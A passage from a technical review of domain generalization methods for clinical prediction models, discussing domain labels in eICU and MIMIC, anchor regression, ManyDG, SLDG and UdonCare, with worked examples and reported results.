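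A three-year range is coarser than the single year that Safe Harbor allows, and it can hide an abrupt change. For example, the US switched to ICD-10 in October 2015, which falls inside the 2014–2016 group, so anyone who wants to separate patients before and after the switch has to look at their ICD codes. According to MIMIC, the older MIMIC-III kept the day of the week and the season but not the approximate year. Researchers can therefore use it to compare weekends with weekdays, but they need the database with three-year ranges to compare early with late periods.

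Region is the incomplete label in eICU. Zhang and colleagues found no region for 1,846 of their 30,680 patients (6%). They treated these patients as a fifth domain called "Missing", which was convenient for choosing model settings. But hospitals without a recorded region need not resemble one another, so the group may not be a meaningful domain.

### When a recorded label divides patients badly

A broad label can average out the differences that a method needs. In the earlier example of a test-order flag and a physiological marker, suppose there are four hospitals of equal size in two regions. The marker is wrong for 25% of patients at every hospital.

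| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag's error in the North | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Flag's error in the South | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When region is the domain label, the flag looks stable because its error is 20% in both regions, so GroupDRO, VREx and IRM all select it, as ERM does. When hospital is the label, the flag's error reaches 35% in the worst hospital, and GroupDRO selects the marker instead. VREx also selects the marker once its penalty weight $\beta$ exceeds about 4.4.

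Finer labels leave fewer patients in each group, so they are not always better. If Zhang and colleagues' patients were spread evenly over eICU's 208 hospitals, each hospital would have about 148 patients and 17 deaths. Loss estimates based on so few deaths vary a lot by chance, so a method that penalises differences between hospitals would partly penalise noise. One compromise between hospital and region is to group hospitals by something likely to affect the records, such as software or laboratory, if the data include it.

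An accurate label can also divide patients in a way that doesn't match how the model will be used. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (Lu and Xu, 2026) used race as the domain label for patients with diabetes at 130 US hospitals. Lu and Xu trained on one racial group at a time and tested on the other three. The groups ranged from 76,099 Caucasian patients to 641 Asian patients. They report an average AUROC gain of about 2 percentage points over the comparison methods, but several of those methods ranked patients worse than chance, so the comparison is weak.

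The experiment tests whether a model works across racial groups, which matters for fairness, but not whether it works at a new hospital. Patients of different races at one hospital share its staff, equipment and coding habits, so a model could pass this test and still fail at another hospital.

### Eight methods with eICU regions

Zhang and colleagues trained on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on 10,827 patients from the South. Their recurrent neural network predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They compared ERM with seven methods that use the region label. One of these, IGA, encourages the gradients of the loss to be similar across domains; earlier sections cover the other six. For each method, they tried ten random combinations of settings, kept the best, and repeated the whole process five times.

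The table gives the average AUROC in the South, with settings chosen using only the training regions. The last three columns are for versions of the data with an added copy of the outcome, which was wrong for 90% of patients in the South. Their headings show how often the copy was wrong in the three training regions.

| Method | Original data | Wrong for 0%, 10%, 20% | Wrong for 20%, 30%, 40% | Wrong for 40%, 50%, 60% |
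|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.879 | 0.305 | 0.694 | 0.865 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.317 | 0.660 | 0.845 |
| IRM | 0.870 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.862 |
| VREx | 0.873 | 0.349 | 0.702 | 0.871 |
| RVP | 0.866 | 0.399 | 0.688 | 0.862 |
| IGA | 0.873 | 0.400 | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| CORAL | 0.870 | 0.359 | 0.709 | 0.872 |
| MLDG | 0.876 | 0.350 | 0.687 | 0.857 |

On the original data, no method beat ERM. An oracle trained only on Southern patients scored 0.852, lower than ERM's 0.879, so there was no loss for the other methods to recover. Zhang and colleagues accept that this test is not a fair way to judge them. They had picked the South because its demographics looked the most distinct, but the difference did not hurt the model. The test does show that enforcing unnecessary invariance hurts performance, which fell in the South when they made the penalties strong.

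The artificial shifts are more informative about what the methods can do. When the copy was highly reliable in training, IGA raised the AUROC from 0.305 to 0.400, which is still worse than guessing. A model that ignored the copy would have scored about 0.88. When the copy was less reliable, the gains were small or absent.

Zhang and colleagues improved performance more by changing how they chose the settings than by changing the method. When they chose settings using the "Missing" group, in which the copy was wrong half the time, ERM's AUROC rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best alternative, IRM, reached 0.733. However, they had designed that group to be intermediate between the training regions and the South, and modellers seldom have such a group.

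In another test, they added noise to patients' admission weight and varied how the noise related to the outcome in each region. Widening the differences between the training regions raised ERM's AUROC from 0.388 to 0.556 and RVP's from 0.418 to 0.655. The labels are more useful when the domains they define differ clearly.

They also removed patients selectively, so that death was much more common among men in all three training regions (80% against 5% in the Midwest) and more common among women in the South (50% against 10%). ERM scored 0.766 and the best alternative scored 0.782, both far below the Southern oracle's 0.886. Adding sex as an input lowered ERM's score to 0.652, and no method scored above 0.657.

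Adding the missing diagnosis worked in the fever example because each diagnosis carried the same risk at both hospitals. Here the relation between sex and risk reversed between training and test, so adding sex gave the model a more direct way to learn a pattern that would not hold in the test data.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods under a genuine shift, though on chest X-rays instead of health records. They trained on US hospitals and tested on a hospital abroad. For pneumonia, ERM scored 0.718, CORAL 0.756 and the oracle 0.841, but ERM's score varied by about 0.05 between repetitions. When one model predicted eight findings at once, ERM scored 0.862 and none of the other methods did better. The choice of the South therefore can't be the only reason the other methods failed to beat ERM.

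### Admission periods in MIMIC-IV

Guo and colleagues studied a real shift over time by dividing intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV into four periods (2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019), each with 9,042 to 10,289 patients. Four hours after admission, their neural networks predicted death within a week, sepsis within a week, the start of invasive ventilation within a day, and a further stay of more than three days.

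The study first measured how much performance ERM models trained on 2008–2010 data lost on later patients. The largest loss was for sepsis in 2017–2019, where the AUROC was 0.090 lower than that of a model trained on patients from that period. Losses for death and ventilation were smaller. In the study's example of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the old model would miss about one more of the 11 than its original performance suggested.

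They then trained on all three earlier periods and used the period as the domain label for IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL, adversarial training and a method that matches the distribution of predictions between periods. For a fair comparison, they also trained ERM on the same years. ERM gained up to 0.049 in AUROC from the additional, more recent patients, and this gain would have been wrongly attributed to the other methods if they had been compared with the 2008–2010 model.

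Compared with the fair baseline, some models were significantly better and others significantly worse, all by small amounts. ERM still fell as much as 0.071 short of a model trained on 2017–2019 data, so there was room to improve. Giving the matching methods between 100 and 1,500 patient records from 2017–2019, without outcomes, also made no meaningful difference.

When Guo and colleagues tuned the methods on source patients, the search tended to choose penalties too weak to have much effect. They also tried stronger penalties, which did not help, so weak penalties aren't the whole explanation. The three earlier periods may not have differed from one another in the ways that 2017–2019 differed from all of them, in which case comparing them could not have shown what was about to change.

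### Anchor regression across nine databases

Londschien and colleagues report more favourable results with anchor regression, a method that penalises a model when its average error differs from zero in a domain. Write $r_i = y_i - f(x_i)$ for the error on observation $i$ and $\bar r_e$ for the average error in domain $e$, which contains $n_e$ of the $n$ observations. Dividing their formula by $n$ gives

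$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2 \;+\; (\gamma-1)\sum_{e}\frac{n_e}{n}\,\bar r_e^{\,2}$$

The recorded domain label, called an anchor, determines which errors are averaged together. With $\gamma = 1$ the penalty disappears, leaving ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ grows, the model has to get closer to the correct average in every domain.

Suppose a model has a mean squared error of 1.00, and its average errors at two equally large hospitals are +0.3 and −0.3. A second model has a mean squared error of 1.05 and average errors of +0.1 and −0.1. Their objectives are $1.00 + 0.09(\gamma-1)$ and $1.05 + 0.01(\gamma-1)$, so anchor regression selects the second model when $\gamma$ exceeds about 1.6.

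For linear models, the method is guaranteed to minimise the worst error over new domains that differ in the same directions as the training domains, but by a larger amount that $\gamma$ controls. The guarantee assumes that domains differ through shifts that are linear in the anchor. The penalty can be zero even when a relation changes between domains. In the original three-hospital example, the flag model overstates risk for some patients at hospital B and understates it for an equal number of others. Its average error is zero at both training hospitals, so anchor regression would keep the flag.

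Londschien and colleagues developed anchor boosting, a nonlinear version of anchor regression, for clinical data. It adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to further reduce the anchor objective. Anchor regression's guarantee for linear models doesn't carry over. However, trees predict a constant outside the range of their training data, so they don't extrapolate wildly when a new hospital has unusual patients.

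The study covered 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, with the database as the domain label. The researchers trained models to predict creatinine, lactate, acute kidney injury and circulatory failure, and tested them on each of the six databases in the table above after training on the other five. They used the remaining three databases only for testing because they expected these to be especially different. One came from a group of hospitals around Chicago, one from a Chinese children's hospital, and one from Chinese patients with suspected infections.

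For predictions of creatinine 24 hours ahead, anchor boosting lowered the mean squared error by about 1% for four of the targets and about 3% for the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression lowered it by about 1% to 3% for Salzburg and the two Chinese databases. Results for other outcomes were mixed, but the methods often helped with the most unusual targets.

Such percentages are hard to interpret, so Londschien and colleagues estimated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model. For some targets, including the older Boston data, matching the best anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the model without the penalty. The children's hospital had the largest percentage gain, but a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients there could match even the improved external model.

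These gains also assume a good choice of $\gamma$, which is difficult without target data. When the researchers chose it by leaving out one training database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for similar databases but too small for the three unusual ones. The best $\gamma$ also depended on the model's ordinary regularisation. For linear models, making that regularisation ten times stronger lowered the best $\gamma$ by about a factor of ten. The 1% to 3% gain is therefore what the method can achieve with a well-chosen $\gamma$, and a hospital may gain less.

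### Diabetes readmissions at a rural hospital

Abdel Hai, Weiner and colleagues used the hospital system as the domain label in *Domain generalization for enhanced predictions of hospital readmission on unseen domains* (2024). Their neural network, ERR-DGN, converts records from each source into a common representation and penalises differences between the sources' averages. They used data on 201,688 patients with diabetes from urban, suburban, rural and mixed systems, and tested predictions of 30-day readmission on 67,066 patients at a rural hospital that had supplied no training data.

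The network reached an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the baseline models. F1 combines precision and recall, and its value depends on the chosen alarm threshold and on how common readmission is. The gain therefore doesn't show whether the network ranked patients better, and the score isn't comparable with the AUROCs above. The result also comes from a single held-out hospital, and Zhang and colleagues' experience with the South is a reason to test on several.

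Performance peaked with three training sites, which suggests that a few varied sites may be enough. Performance stayed fairly stable for three years and declined in the fourth. Abdel Hai and colleagues therefore recommend retraining at least every three years.

### Why the results differ

The variety of the training domains probably explains part of this. Guo and colleagues compared three periods at one hospital, while Londschien and colleagues used databases from several countries with different equipment, treatment policies and patients. The artificial shifts in eICU support this explanation, since methods did better when the training regions differed more. Variety can't be the only factor, because the diabetes network gained nothing from more than three sites.

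In the eICU test, ERM's AUROC varied by about 0.015 between repetitions, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of 1%. Londschien and colleagues had far more data and looked for gains of that size.

They also measured something different. Anchor regression targets a model's average error at each hospital, which affects squared error but not how the model ranks that hospital's patients. This is only a partial explanation, because anchor boosting also raised AUPRC, which depends on ranking, by about 4% for acute kidney injury at the children's hospital.

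The favourable and unfavourable studies agree on tuning more than their conclusions suggest. In both the MIMIC-IV and nine-database studies, researchers chose weak penalties based on the source data. Londschien and colleagues' graphs show that stronger penalties would have helped on some targets, but a modeller without target data wouldn't know which targets.

Newer studies give little reason to expect large gains from changing the training objective. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) benchmarked alternatives to ERM and found that none significantly beat it overall. The best gained 0.8 percentage points in accuracy. Health records may behave differently, but the clinical results show the same pattern.

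The choice of model can matter more. In 2026, *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared ordinary models moved between a European university hospital and MIMIC-IV. For readmission, the loss in one direction ranged from 1.15 points on a 100-point scale for a decision tree to 9.56 for a neural network. In the other direction, logistic regression lost 4.26 points and a large ensemble of trees lost 9.17. A model can lose little and still predict poorly, but logistic regression also had the best external score in one of the two directions, so it is a sensible comparison for any method that uses domain labels.

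The domain label may not need to be as exact as the theory implies. Londschien and colleagues repeated their lactate experiment with other anchors: a combination of database, ward, insurance, admission type and year; the diagnosis codes; and the individual patient. With the linear model, every choice could reduce the error for Salzburg, the Chicago hospitals and the children's hospital. Diagnosis codes helped even though the theory requires an anchor that the patient's illness doesn't influence.

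The patient identifier is the most widely available of these labels, since all six databases in the table have one. It can define groups because each patient contributes several observations, about seven on average in MIMIC-IV's lactate data. The penalty then applies to the model's average error for each patient, and the modeller doesn't need to know which hospital or period the patient came from.

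## Treating each patient as a separate domain

Anchor regression can use the patient identifier as a domain label, and so can *ManyDG* (Yang, Westover and Sun, 2023), which treats every patient as a separate domain. Its neural network estimates which part of a record reflects the individual patient and removes that part before making a prediction.

The part to be removed is what they call patient covariates, the personal characteristics and recording conditions that affect the data but usually not the outcome. Their clearest example is sleep staging from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A recording made at home looks different from one made in a sleep laboratory, but the equipment doesn't determine which stage of sleep the person is in.

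Most standard methods work poorly with so many domains. In Yang and colleagues' seizure data, DANN's domain classifier would have to distinguish between thousands of patients. GroupDRO would concentrate on the patient with the highest loss, who may have only two visits and a high loss by chance. ManyDG uses the same network for every patient, so the network doesn't grow with the number of patients.

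### Estimating the patient component

ManyDG assumes that the data arise in two stages:

$$z \sim p(z), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid z, y)$$

Each patient has a hidden factor $z$, and each of the patient's records $x$ depends on $z$ and on the outcome $y$ for that record. This model suits sleep staging, where the sleep stage produces the signal. It suits readmission prediction less well, because readmission happens after the visit the record describes.

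The network turns a record into a feature vector, $v = \Phi(x)$. A second, smaller network, the domain encoder, estimates the patient factor from those features, $z = q(v)$. The vectors $v$ and $z$ have the same number of dimensions.

Nothing so far makes $z$ describe the patient. Yang and colleagues achieve this through mutual reconstruction, which needs a second record $x'$ from the same patient, with features $v'$, patient factor $z'$ and outcome $y'$. A decoder $r$ tries to reconstruct the features of each record from its own outcome and the patient factor of the other record:

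$$\hat v' = r(z, y'), \qquad \hat v = r(z', y)$$

$$L_{\text{rec}} = -\cos(v, \hat v) - \cos(v', \hat v')$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, so the lowest possible loss is −2.

Suppose a woman with heart failure returns to hospital soon after her first visit but not after her second. To reconstruct the second visit, the decoder receives the outcome "did not return" and the $z$ from the first visit. That outcome doesn't show that she has heart failure, so the reconstruction improves if $z$ includes this diagnosis. Information about a broken wrist that she had only at the first visit would not help. The first outcome would not help either, since the decoder already has the correct outcome for the second visit.

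Two further losses make $z$ usable. The similarity loss, $L_{\text{sim}} = -\cos(z, z')$, encourages both records to give the same patient factor. The mean-matching loss brings the average $z$ close to the average $v$, so that it makes sense to subtract one kind of vector from the other:

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\|\bar z - \bar v\|^2}{\|\bar v\|^2}$$

The bars denote averages over a batch of training records. The full objective adds these three losses to the ordinary prediction loss with equal weights. Mutual reconstruction contributed more to performance than either of the other two in a test on seizure detection.

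### Removing it by projection

ManyDG splits $v$ into a part parallel to $z$, which it removes, and a part perpendicular to $z$, which it keeps:

$$v_{\parallel} = \frac{v \cdot z}{\|z\|^2}\, z, \qquad v_{\perp} = v - v_{\parallel}$$

If $v = (3, 4)$ and $z = (2, 1)$, their dot product is $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 10$ and the squared length of $z$ is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$, so the removed part is $2 \times (2, 1) = (4, 2)$. The kept part is $(3, 4) - (4, 2) = (-1, 2)$. Its dot product with $z$ is $-2 + 2 = 0$, so the two are perpendicular. Doubling $z$ to $(4, 2)$ would give the same result, because only the direction of $z$ matters.

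The final layer predicts the outcome from $v_{\perp}$ alone. Training requires pairs of records, but the trained model needs only one record from a new patient and no identifier.

The projection can remove some differences between hospitals. If a patient makes both visits to a hospital whose monitors read too high, both records contain the same error, and $z$ can capture it. But ManyDG targets features that stay the same across a patient's visits, and a spurious feature may vary. It would therefore not solve the earlier three-hospital example, in which a test-order flag predicts the outcome well at two hospitals and is misleading at the third. Suppose a patient's outcomes at different visits are unrelated. The flag then varies with the outcome from visit to visit, so a $z$ from one visit can't help reconstruct the flag at another. The flag stays in $v_{\perp}$, and the model relies on it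 much as a model trained with ERM does.

### When the removed part predicts the outcome

Now suppose a second patient has $v = (7, 6)$ and the same $z = (2, 1)$. The dot product is 20, the removed part is $(8, 4)$, and the kept part is again $(-1, 2)$. The two patients differ only along $z$, so after the projection the model must give them the same risk. If position along $z$ reflects the severity of chronic kidney disease, and patients with severe disease return more often, the model can no longer use that difference in severity to predict which patient is more likely to return.

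Removing context does not make predictions worse if the context affects the record but not the outcome, as *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes for a related method. Sleep staging nearly meets this condition. But Yang and colleagues mention that people with insomnia spend more time awake and that older people have less REM sleep, so knowing who the patient is helps to predict the stage.

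Readmission prediction is much further from meeting this condition. A readmission model mostly has to distinguish between people, whereas a sleep model mostly has to distinguish between moments in the same person's night. Stable traits such as chronic disease account for much of the difference in readmission risk between people, and mutual reconstruction encourages $z$ to capture these traits, as in the heart failure example.

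The encoder can still preserve information about kidney disease. The projection removes only one direction from a vector that has 128 dimensions in the readmission model. The prediction loss also trains the encoder, so it can learn to represent the disease in a direction that the projection doesn't remove. But unwanted information about the patient can remain in the same way.

Yang and colleagues' main evidence that the projection preserves information about the outcome comes from linear models that predict either the outcome or the patient's identity from $v$. The weights of the two models were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.01 and 0.04. This only weakly suggests that the two kinds of information occupy different dimensions, because two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. The researchers also trained models to predict the outcome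 from the removed part alone. They compare those models' weights with the others but do not report the models' accuracy, which would have measured the lost information more directly.

$z$ may also capture little about individual patients. In the readmission model, the average cosine between two $z$ vectors was 0.962 for vectors from the same patient and 0.952 for vectors from different patients. Yang and colleagues explain that their objective rewards similarity within a patient but not differences between patients, and they point to similar behaviour in a successful method for learning from images.

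If every $z$ points in nearly the same direction, and the average $z$ matches the average $v$, the projection removes roughly the direction of the average feature vector from every patient's features. This may also be why the removed part was usually longer than the kept part. Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that patient covariates make up much of the record, but a large average shared by all patients would produce the same result.

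Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare*, also split a patient's features into two perpendicular parts, but they link both parts to medical concepts such as groups of conditions. A clinician can then see what the model has discarded and check whether it includes a meaningful difference between patients. The method needs unlabelled records from the target, so it is a form of domain adaptation.

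### Results on four tasks

Yang and colleagues tested ManyDG on two EEG tasks and two health-record tasks. The Jaccard score for drug recommendation is the number of drugs that appear in both the recommended and the prescribed lists, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Task | Data | Measure | ERM | Best alternative | ManyDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure detection | EEG, six patterns | Accuracy | 0.645 | 0.659 | 0.675 |
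| Sleep staging | EEG, five stages | Accuracy | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| Drug recommendation | MIMIC-III | Jaccard | 0.486 | 0.499 | 0.518 |
| Readmission within 15 days | eICU | AUPRC | 0.704 | 0.717 | 0.726 |

The gain in drug recommendation is the clearer of the two health-record results. Patients received about 12 drugs per visit. If the model also recommends 12, raising the Jaccard score from 0.499 to 0.518 means roughly one more correct drug in every five visits. The model's inputs include diagnosis codes from the same visit, which doctors usually don't have yet when they choose drugs on admission.

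For readmission, ManyDG's lead over the best alternative, IRM, was smaller than the variation between repeated runs and was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Its lead in sleep staging was not significant either, and it scored slightly below the best alternative on a measure that weights every sleep stage equally.

The details of ManyDG seem to matter, because a simpler design scored barely above ERM, with 0.490 for drug recommendation and 0.705 for readmission. The simpler design had separate encoders for the patient and the outcome, reconstructed each record from its own features, and used a penalty to keep the patient and outcome features perpendicular.

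The readmission rate behind these AUPRCs is unclear. Yang and colleagues list 84% of eICU stays as "hospitalized" and 16% as "non-hospitalized". If 84% were the readmission rate, random guessing would score 0.84, above every method in the table. The two labels are probably reversed, since Wu and colleagues found a readmission rate of 15% in the same database.

Even then, 0.726 is far above the 0.219 that Wu and colleagues' oracle model achieved for 15-day readmission in the Midwest. Wu and colleagues' model predicted readmission 12 hours after admission, while Yang and colleagues used events from the whole intensive care stay. This difference may explain part of the gap, but the two scores don't measure the same task.

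### New patients, but not new hospitals

For every task, Yang and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the data to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing, and repeated this with five random seeds. They define the problem as prediction for new patients, which implies that all of a patient's records should be in the same part. But when describing the split, they don't say whether they divided patients or individual records. If they divided records, the model could have been trained and tested on different visits by the same patient, which would inflate the scores. The *ManyDG* code repository has a separate file for each task's split, so anyone reusing these benchmarks should check the relevant file first.

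Even a correct split by patient doesn't test how well a model works at another hospital or in another period, because patients from the same hospitals and years appear in both the training and test data. The results in the table therefore show how well ManyDG works on new patients from those hospitals and years, although later studies that held out regions or periods also found it more accurate than ERM.

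### What the training data must contain

ManyDG needs at least two records per patient in training, which can exclude most of a dataset. For drug recommendation, Yang and colleagues dropped everyone with a single visit and were left with 6,350 patients, although MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adults. Wu and colleagues' eICU cohort had 149,227 visits by 116,075 patients, so at least 71% of those patients had only one visit.

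Patients with several visits tend to be sicker than those with one, so excluding single-visit patients creates its own covariate shift. For a readmission model, this exclusion also selects partly on the outcome, because it leaves out patients who never come back.

A modeller could instead split one stay into several periods and treat each as a record. This keeps more patients, but it changes what $z$ captures. Periods from the same stay share the acute illness as well as the patient's lasting traits, so ManyDG may treat an illness such as pneumonia as a patient covariate and remove it. The method works best when each patient has many records with different outcomes, as in an EEG recording.

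The identifier must also link a patient's admissions reliably, which HiRID's doesn't. If a database gives one person two identifiers, the modeller loses useful pairs and may put the same person in both the training and test data. If it gives two people the same identifier, the modeller ends up using mutual reconstruction to find traits that they share only by chance.

Computing time is less of an obstacle. Yang and colleagues found that ManyDG took 3% to 12% longer to train than ERM. Hu and colleagues measured a 70% increase for drug recommendation on MIMIC-III, but this added only about two seconds to each pass through the data.

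Hu and colleagues consider one domain per patient too fine-grained and unstable for training, and Wu and colleagues argue that similar patients can share a domain. ManyDG stores nothing separately for each patient, so the number of domains is not itself a problem for it. The stronger objection is that two visits provide little evidence of what is stable about a person. A group of similar patients would provide more evidence, but the modeller would first have to decide which patients are similar.

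## Finding patient groups by clustering or from a disease hierarchy

Grouping patients into domains requires deciding which patients count as similar. Wu and colleagues' method, SLDG, clusters the feature vectors that a network computes from patients' records. In UdonCare, Hu and colleagues instead take the groups from an existing classification of diseases and choose how finely to divide it.

### Latent domains in images

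Both methods build on *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, in which Matsuura and Harada trained networks on mixed collections of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They clustered the training images, used the cluster numbers as domain labels for adversarial training, and repeated the clustering in every pass through the data. A network trained to recognise objects tends to arrange its features by object rather than by domain, so they clustered the means and standard deviations of features from the network's early layers. These statistics mostly reflect an image's style. Average accuracy on a held-out style was 74.4%, compared with 72.3% for ERM and 74.1% for the same method with the true domain labels. Clustering the early-layer features themselves gave only 72.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from using their means and standard deviations.

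*Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) clusters the early-layer features of medical images separately within each diagnosis, so that the clusters reflect things like the camera or the patient's skin tone rather than the disease.

Health records have no obvious equivalent of style, so a clinical method needs some other way to choose what to cluster.

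### SLDG: separate clusters for each type of event

SLDG starts with a network trained for 40 passes through the data to predict the outcome of interest, such as readmission. The network converts each event in a visit into a vector. SLDG then averages the visit's vectors within each type of event, such as diagnoses, treatments or medications, to get one vector per type. If a visit has no events of some type, SLDG uses a summary of the whole visit in place of that type's vector.

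SLDG clusters each type separately. It first compresses the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. It then runs k-means, which assigns each patient to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres, for every $k$ from 2 to 10. It keeps the $k$ with the highest silhouette score. For one patient, the silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to other patients in the same cluster and $b$ is the average distance to patients in the nearest other cluster. With $a=2$ and $b=5$, the silhouette is 0.6. The maximum is 1, and a negative value means that the patient is closer to another cluster. The score for a clustering is the average over all patients.

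Next, SLDG splits each cluster into five sub-clusters. It keeps only those with at least 500 patients and a higher silhouette than the original cluster. This step can find small groups that the first one missed.

Clustering each type of event separately keeps the number of groups manageable. Four types of event with five clusters each give 20 groups, and every patient belongs to four of them. If each combination of clusters were its own group, there would be $5^4 = 625$. Wu and colleagues' 116,075 eICU patients would then average about 186 per group, well below the 500-patient minimum. Dividing the same patients into five clusters for one type of event gives an average of about 23,000 per group.

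The separation is only partial. The network combines information from the whole visit before SLDG averages the vectors by type, so a medication vector can also reflect the patient's diagnoses. This helps when the meaning of a drug depends on the disease, but it may also make the medication clusters partly repeat the diagnosis clusters.

The largest clusters that Wu and colleagues found make clinical sense. The common events were sepsis, infection and kidney failure in one of the two largest diagnosis clusters, and cardiac arrest and congestive heart failure in the other. Propofol, lorazepam and fentanyl, which doctors use for sedation and pain relief, dominated one medication cluster, and ventilation and intubation dominated one treatment cluster. Ventilated patients usually receive sedatives, so these last two clusters probably share many patients.

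SLDG clusters the network's vectors after the network has learned to predict the outcome, so the clusters may partly separate high-risk from low-risk patients, much as image clusters can separate dogs from houses. Matsuura and Harada checked for this problem by measuring how closely their clusters matched the object categories, and found little overlap. A modeller using SLDG can compare outcome rates between clusters, although real clinical groups could also differ in their outcome rates.

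### A classifier for each cluster

After clustering, SLDG trains a small classifier for each group. For readmission, each classifier has two reference points, or prototypes. One starts as the average vector of patients in the group who returned to hospital, and the other as the average of those who did not. If a new patient's vector is at distance $d^+$ from the "returned" prototype and $d^-$ from the other, the classifier predicts a risk of

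$$c = \frac{e^{-d^+}}{e^{-d^+}+e^{-d^-}}$$

A gate gives more weight to groups whose centres are closer to the patient. For a group $k$ whose centre is at distance $d_k$, the weight is $g_k = e^{-d_k}/\sum_j e^{-d_j}$. SLDG takes the weighted average of the classifiers within each type of event and then the plain average over types.

Suppose there are two diagnosis groups, and a patient is at distance 0.5 from the centre of group 1 and 1.5 from the centre of group 2. The gate gives the groups weights of 0.73 and 0.27. In group 1, the patient is at distance 1 from the "returned" prototype and 3 from the other, so the predicted risk is 0.88. In group 2, the distances are reversed, so the predicted risk is 0.12. The diagnosis prediction is $0.73 \times 0.88 + 0.27 \times 0.12 = 0.68$. If treatments, medications and laboratory tests give risks of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10, the final risk is 0.32.

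The gate assigns patients to groups from their records, so a new hospital doesn't need to do this itself. *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar idea for models that combine images and text, treating an unseen domain as a combination of domains found in the training data.

In each of three training rounds, SLDG repeats the clustering, resets the classifiers and gates, and trains everything for 20 passes through the data. The prototypes are one reason for the 500-patient minimum. With a death rate of 4%, a group of 500 would have only about 20 deaths to form the "died" prototype from.

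SLDG minimises the average loss over all source patients. Unlike GroupDRO or IRM, it does not penalise relations that differ between groups. It is essentially ERM with a network designed to treat groups of patients differently.

### Results for SLDG

Wu and colleagues tested SLDG on eICU patients from the Midwest and on MIMIC-IV patients admitted from 2014 onwards. The table shows AUPRC. The fourth column gives results for a version of SLDG that uses ordinary k-means instead of two-step clustering, with the same number of clusters.

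| Task | ERM | Best other method | SLDG with ordinary k-means | SLDG | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, readmission | 0.104 | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.186 | 0.219 |
| eICU, death in hospital | 0.230 | 0.259 | 0.249 | 0.268 | 0.271 |
| MIMIC-IV, readmission | 0.237 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.274 | 0.282 |
| MIMIC-IV, death within 90 days | 0.374 | 0.393 | 0.388 | 0.416 | 0.428 |

For readmission in the Midwest, SLDG closed about 70% of the gap between ERM and the oracle, and about two-thirds of the gap in AUROC, where it scored 0.623. In MIMIC-IV, it closed about 80% of the gap for both outcomes. Among the other methods, Matsuura and Harada's did best in three of the four tasks, and ManyDG did best at predicting deaths in eICU. DANN and MLDG, which used region as the domain label, scored only 0.135 and 0.104 for readmission in the Midwest.

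SLDG's performance depended heavily on the clustering algorithm. With ordinary k-means, it lost almost half of its advantage over ERM in predicting readmission in the Midwest, and with a Gaussian mixture model it did slightly worse, at 0.143. Wu and colleagues conclude that simple clustering misses small but important groups.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gain comes from the groups. SLDG also differs from ERM in its prototypes, its gates and how it averages over event types, and these might help even if the groups were meaningless. Assigning patients to random groups of the same sizes would help distinguish between the two explanations.

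Wu and colleagues also compared the silhouette scores of groups found by SLDG, by Matsuura and Harada's method and by a third method without explicit clustering. SLDG scored highest, partly because it selects its clusters by silhouette score. Even so, well-separated clusters may not be the domains that matter for prediction.

In the readmission test, performance rose and then fell as Wu and colleagues increased the number of clusters or training rounds. They attribute the decline to overfitting. Matsuura and Harada found no significant relation between the number of clusters and accuracy. Their clusters all share one classifier, so adding clusters doesn't split the training data among more classifiers.

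SLDG adds little computing time. Training took 79 minutes on eICU, compared with 67 for ERM.

### UdonCare: choosing groups from the ICD-9 tree

Hu and colleagues object that groups found by clustering patients are very sensitive to the training data and ignore medical knowledge. UdonCare takes its groups from ICD-9, which arranges diagnosis codes in a tree. For example, diseases of the circulatory system include hypertensive disease, which includes essential hypertension, which includes several codes. Groups get narrower further down the tree, and UdonCare can choose different levels in different branches.

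UdonCare represents each code as a vector so that it can measure how similar two codes are. It takes the vectors for codes in the training data from the prediction network. For other codes, ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on clinical text, converts the disease name into a vector. A parent node's vector is the average of the vectors below it. UdonCare then works through pairs of codes, starting with the most similar, and moves the vector of each pair's closest shared ancestor towards the vectors of the two codes. It stops when it reaches pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3.

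Every node $n$ then receives a score:

$$S(n) = e^{\text{purity}(n)} + \alpha \cdot \text{coverage}(n) \cdot \text{depth}(n)$$

Purity is the average similarity between the node's vector and the codes below it. Coverage is the share of all codes that lie below the node, which favours broad groups. Depth is the node's level divided by the number of levels, which favours narrow ones. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of coverage and depth.

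UdonCare works up from the bottom of the tree and compares each parent with its children:

- If the parent scores higher than every child, UdonCare keeps the parent as one group.
- If the parent scores lower than every child, UdonCare keeps the children as separate groups.
- If the parent's score is in between, UdonCare keeps the parent for now and marks it as undecided.

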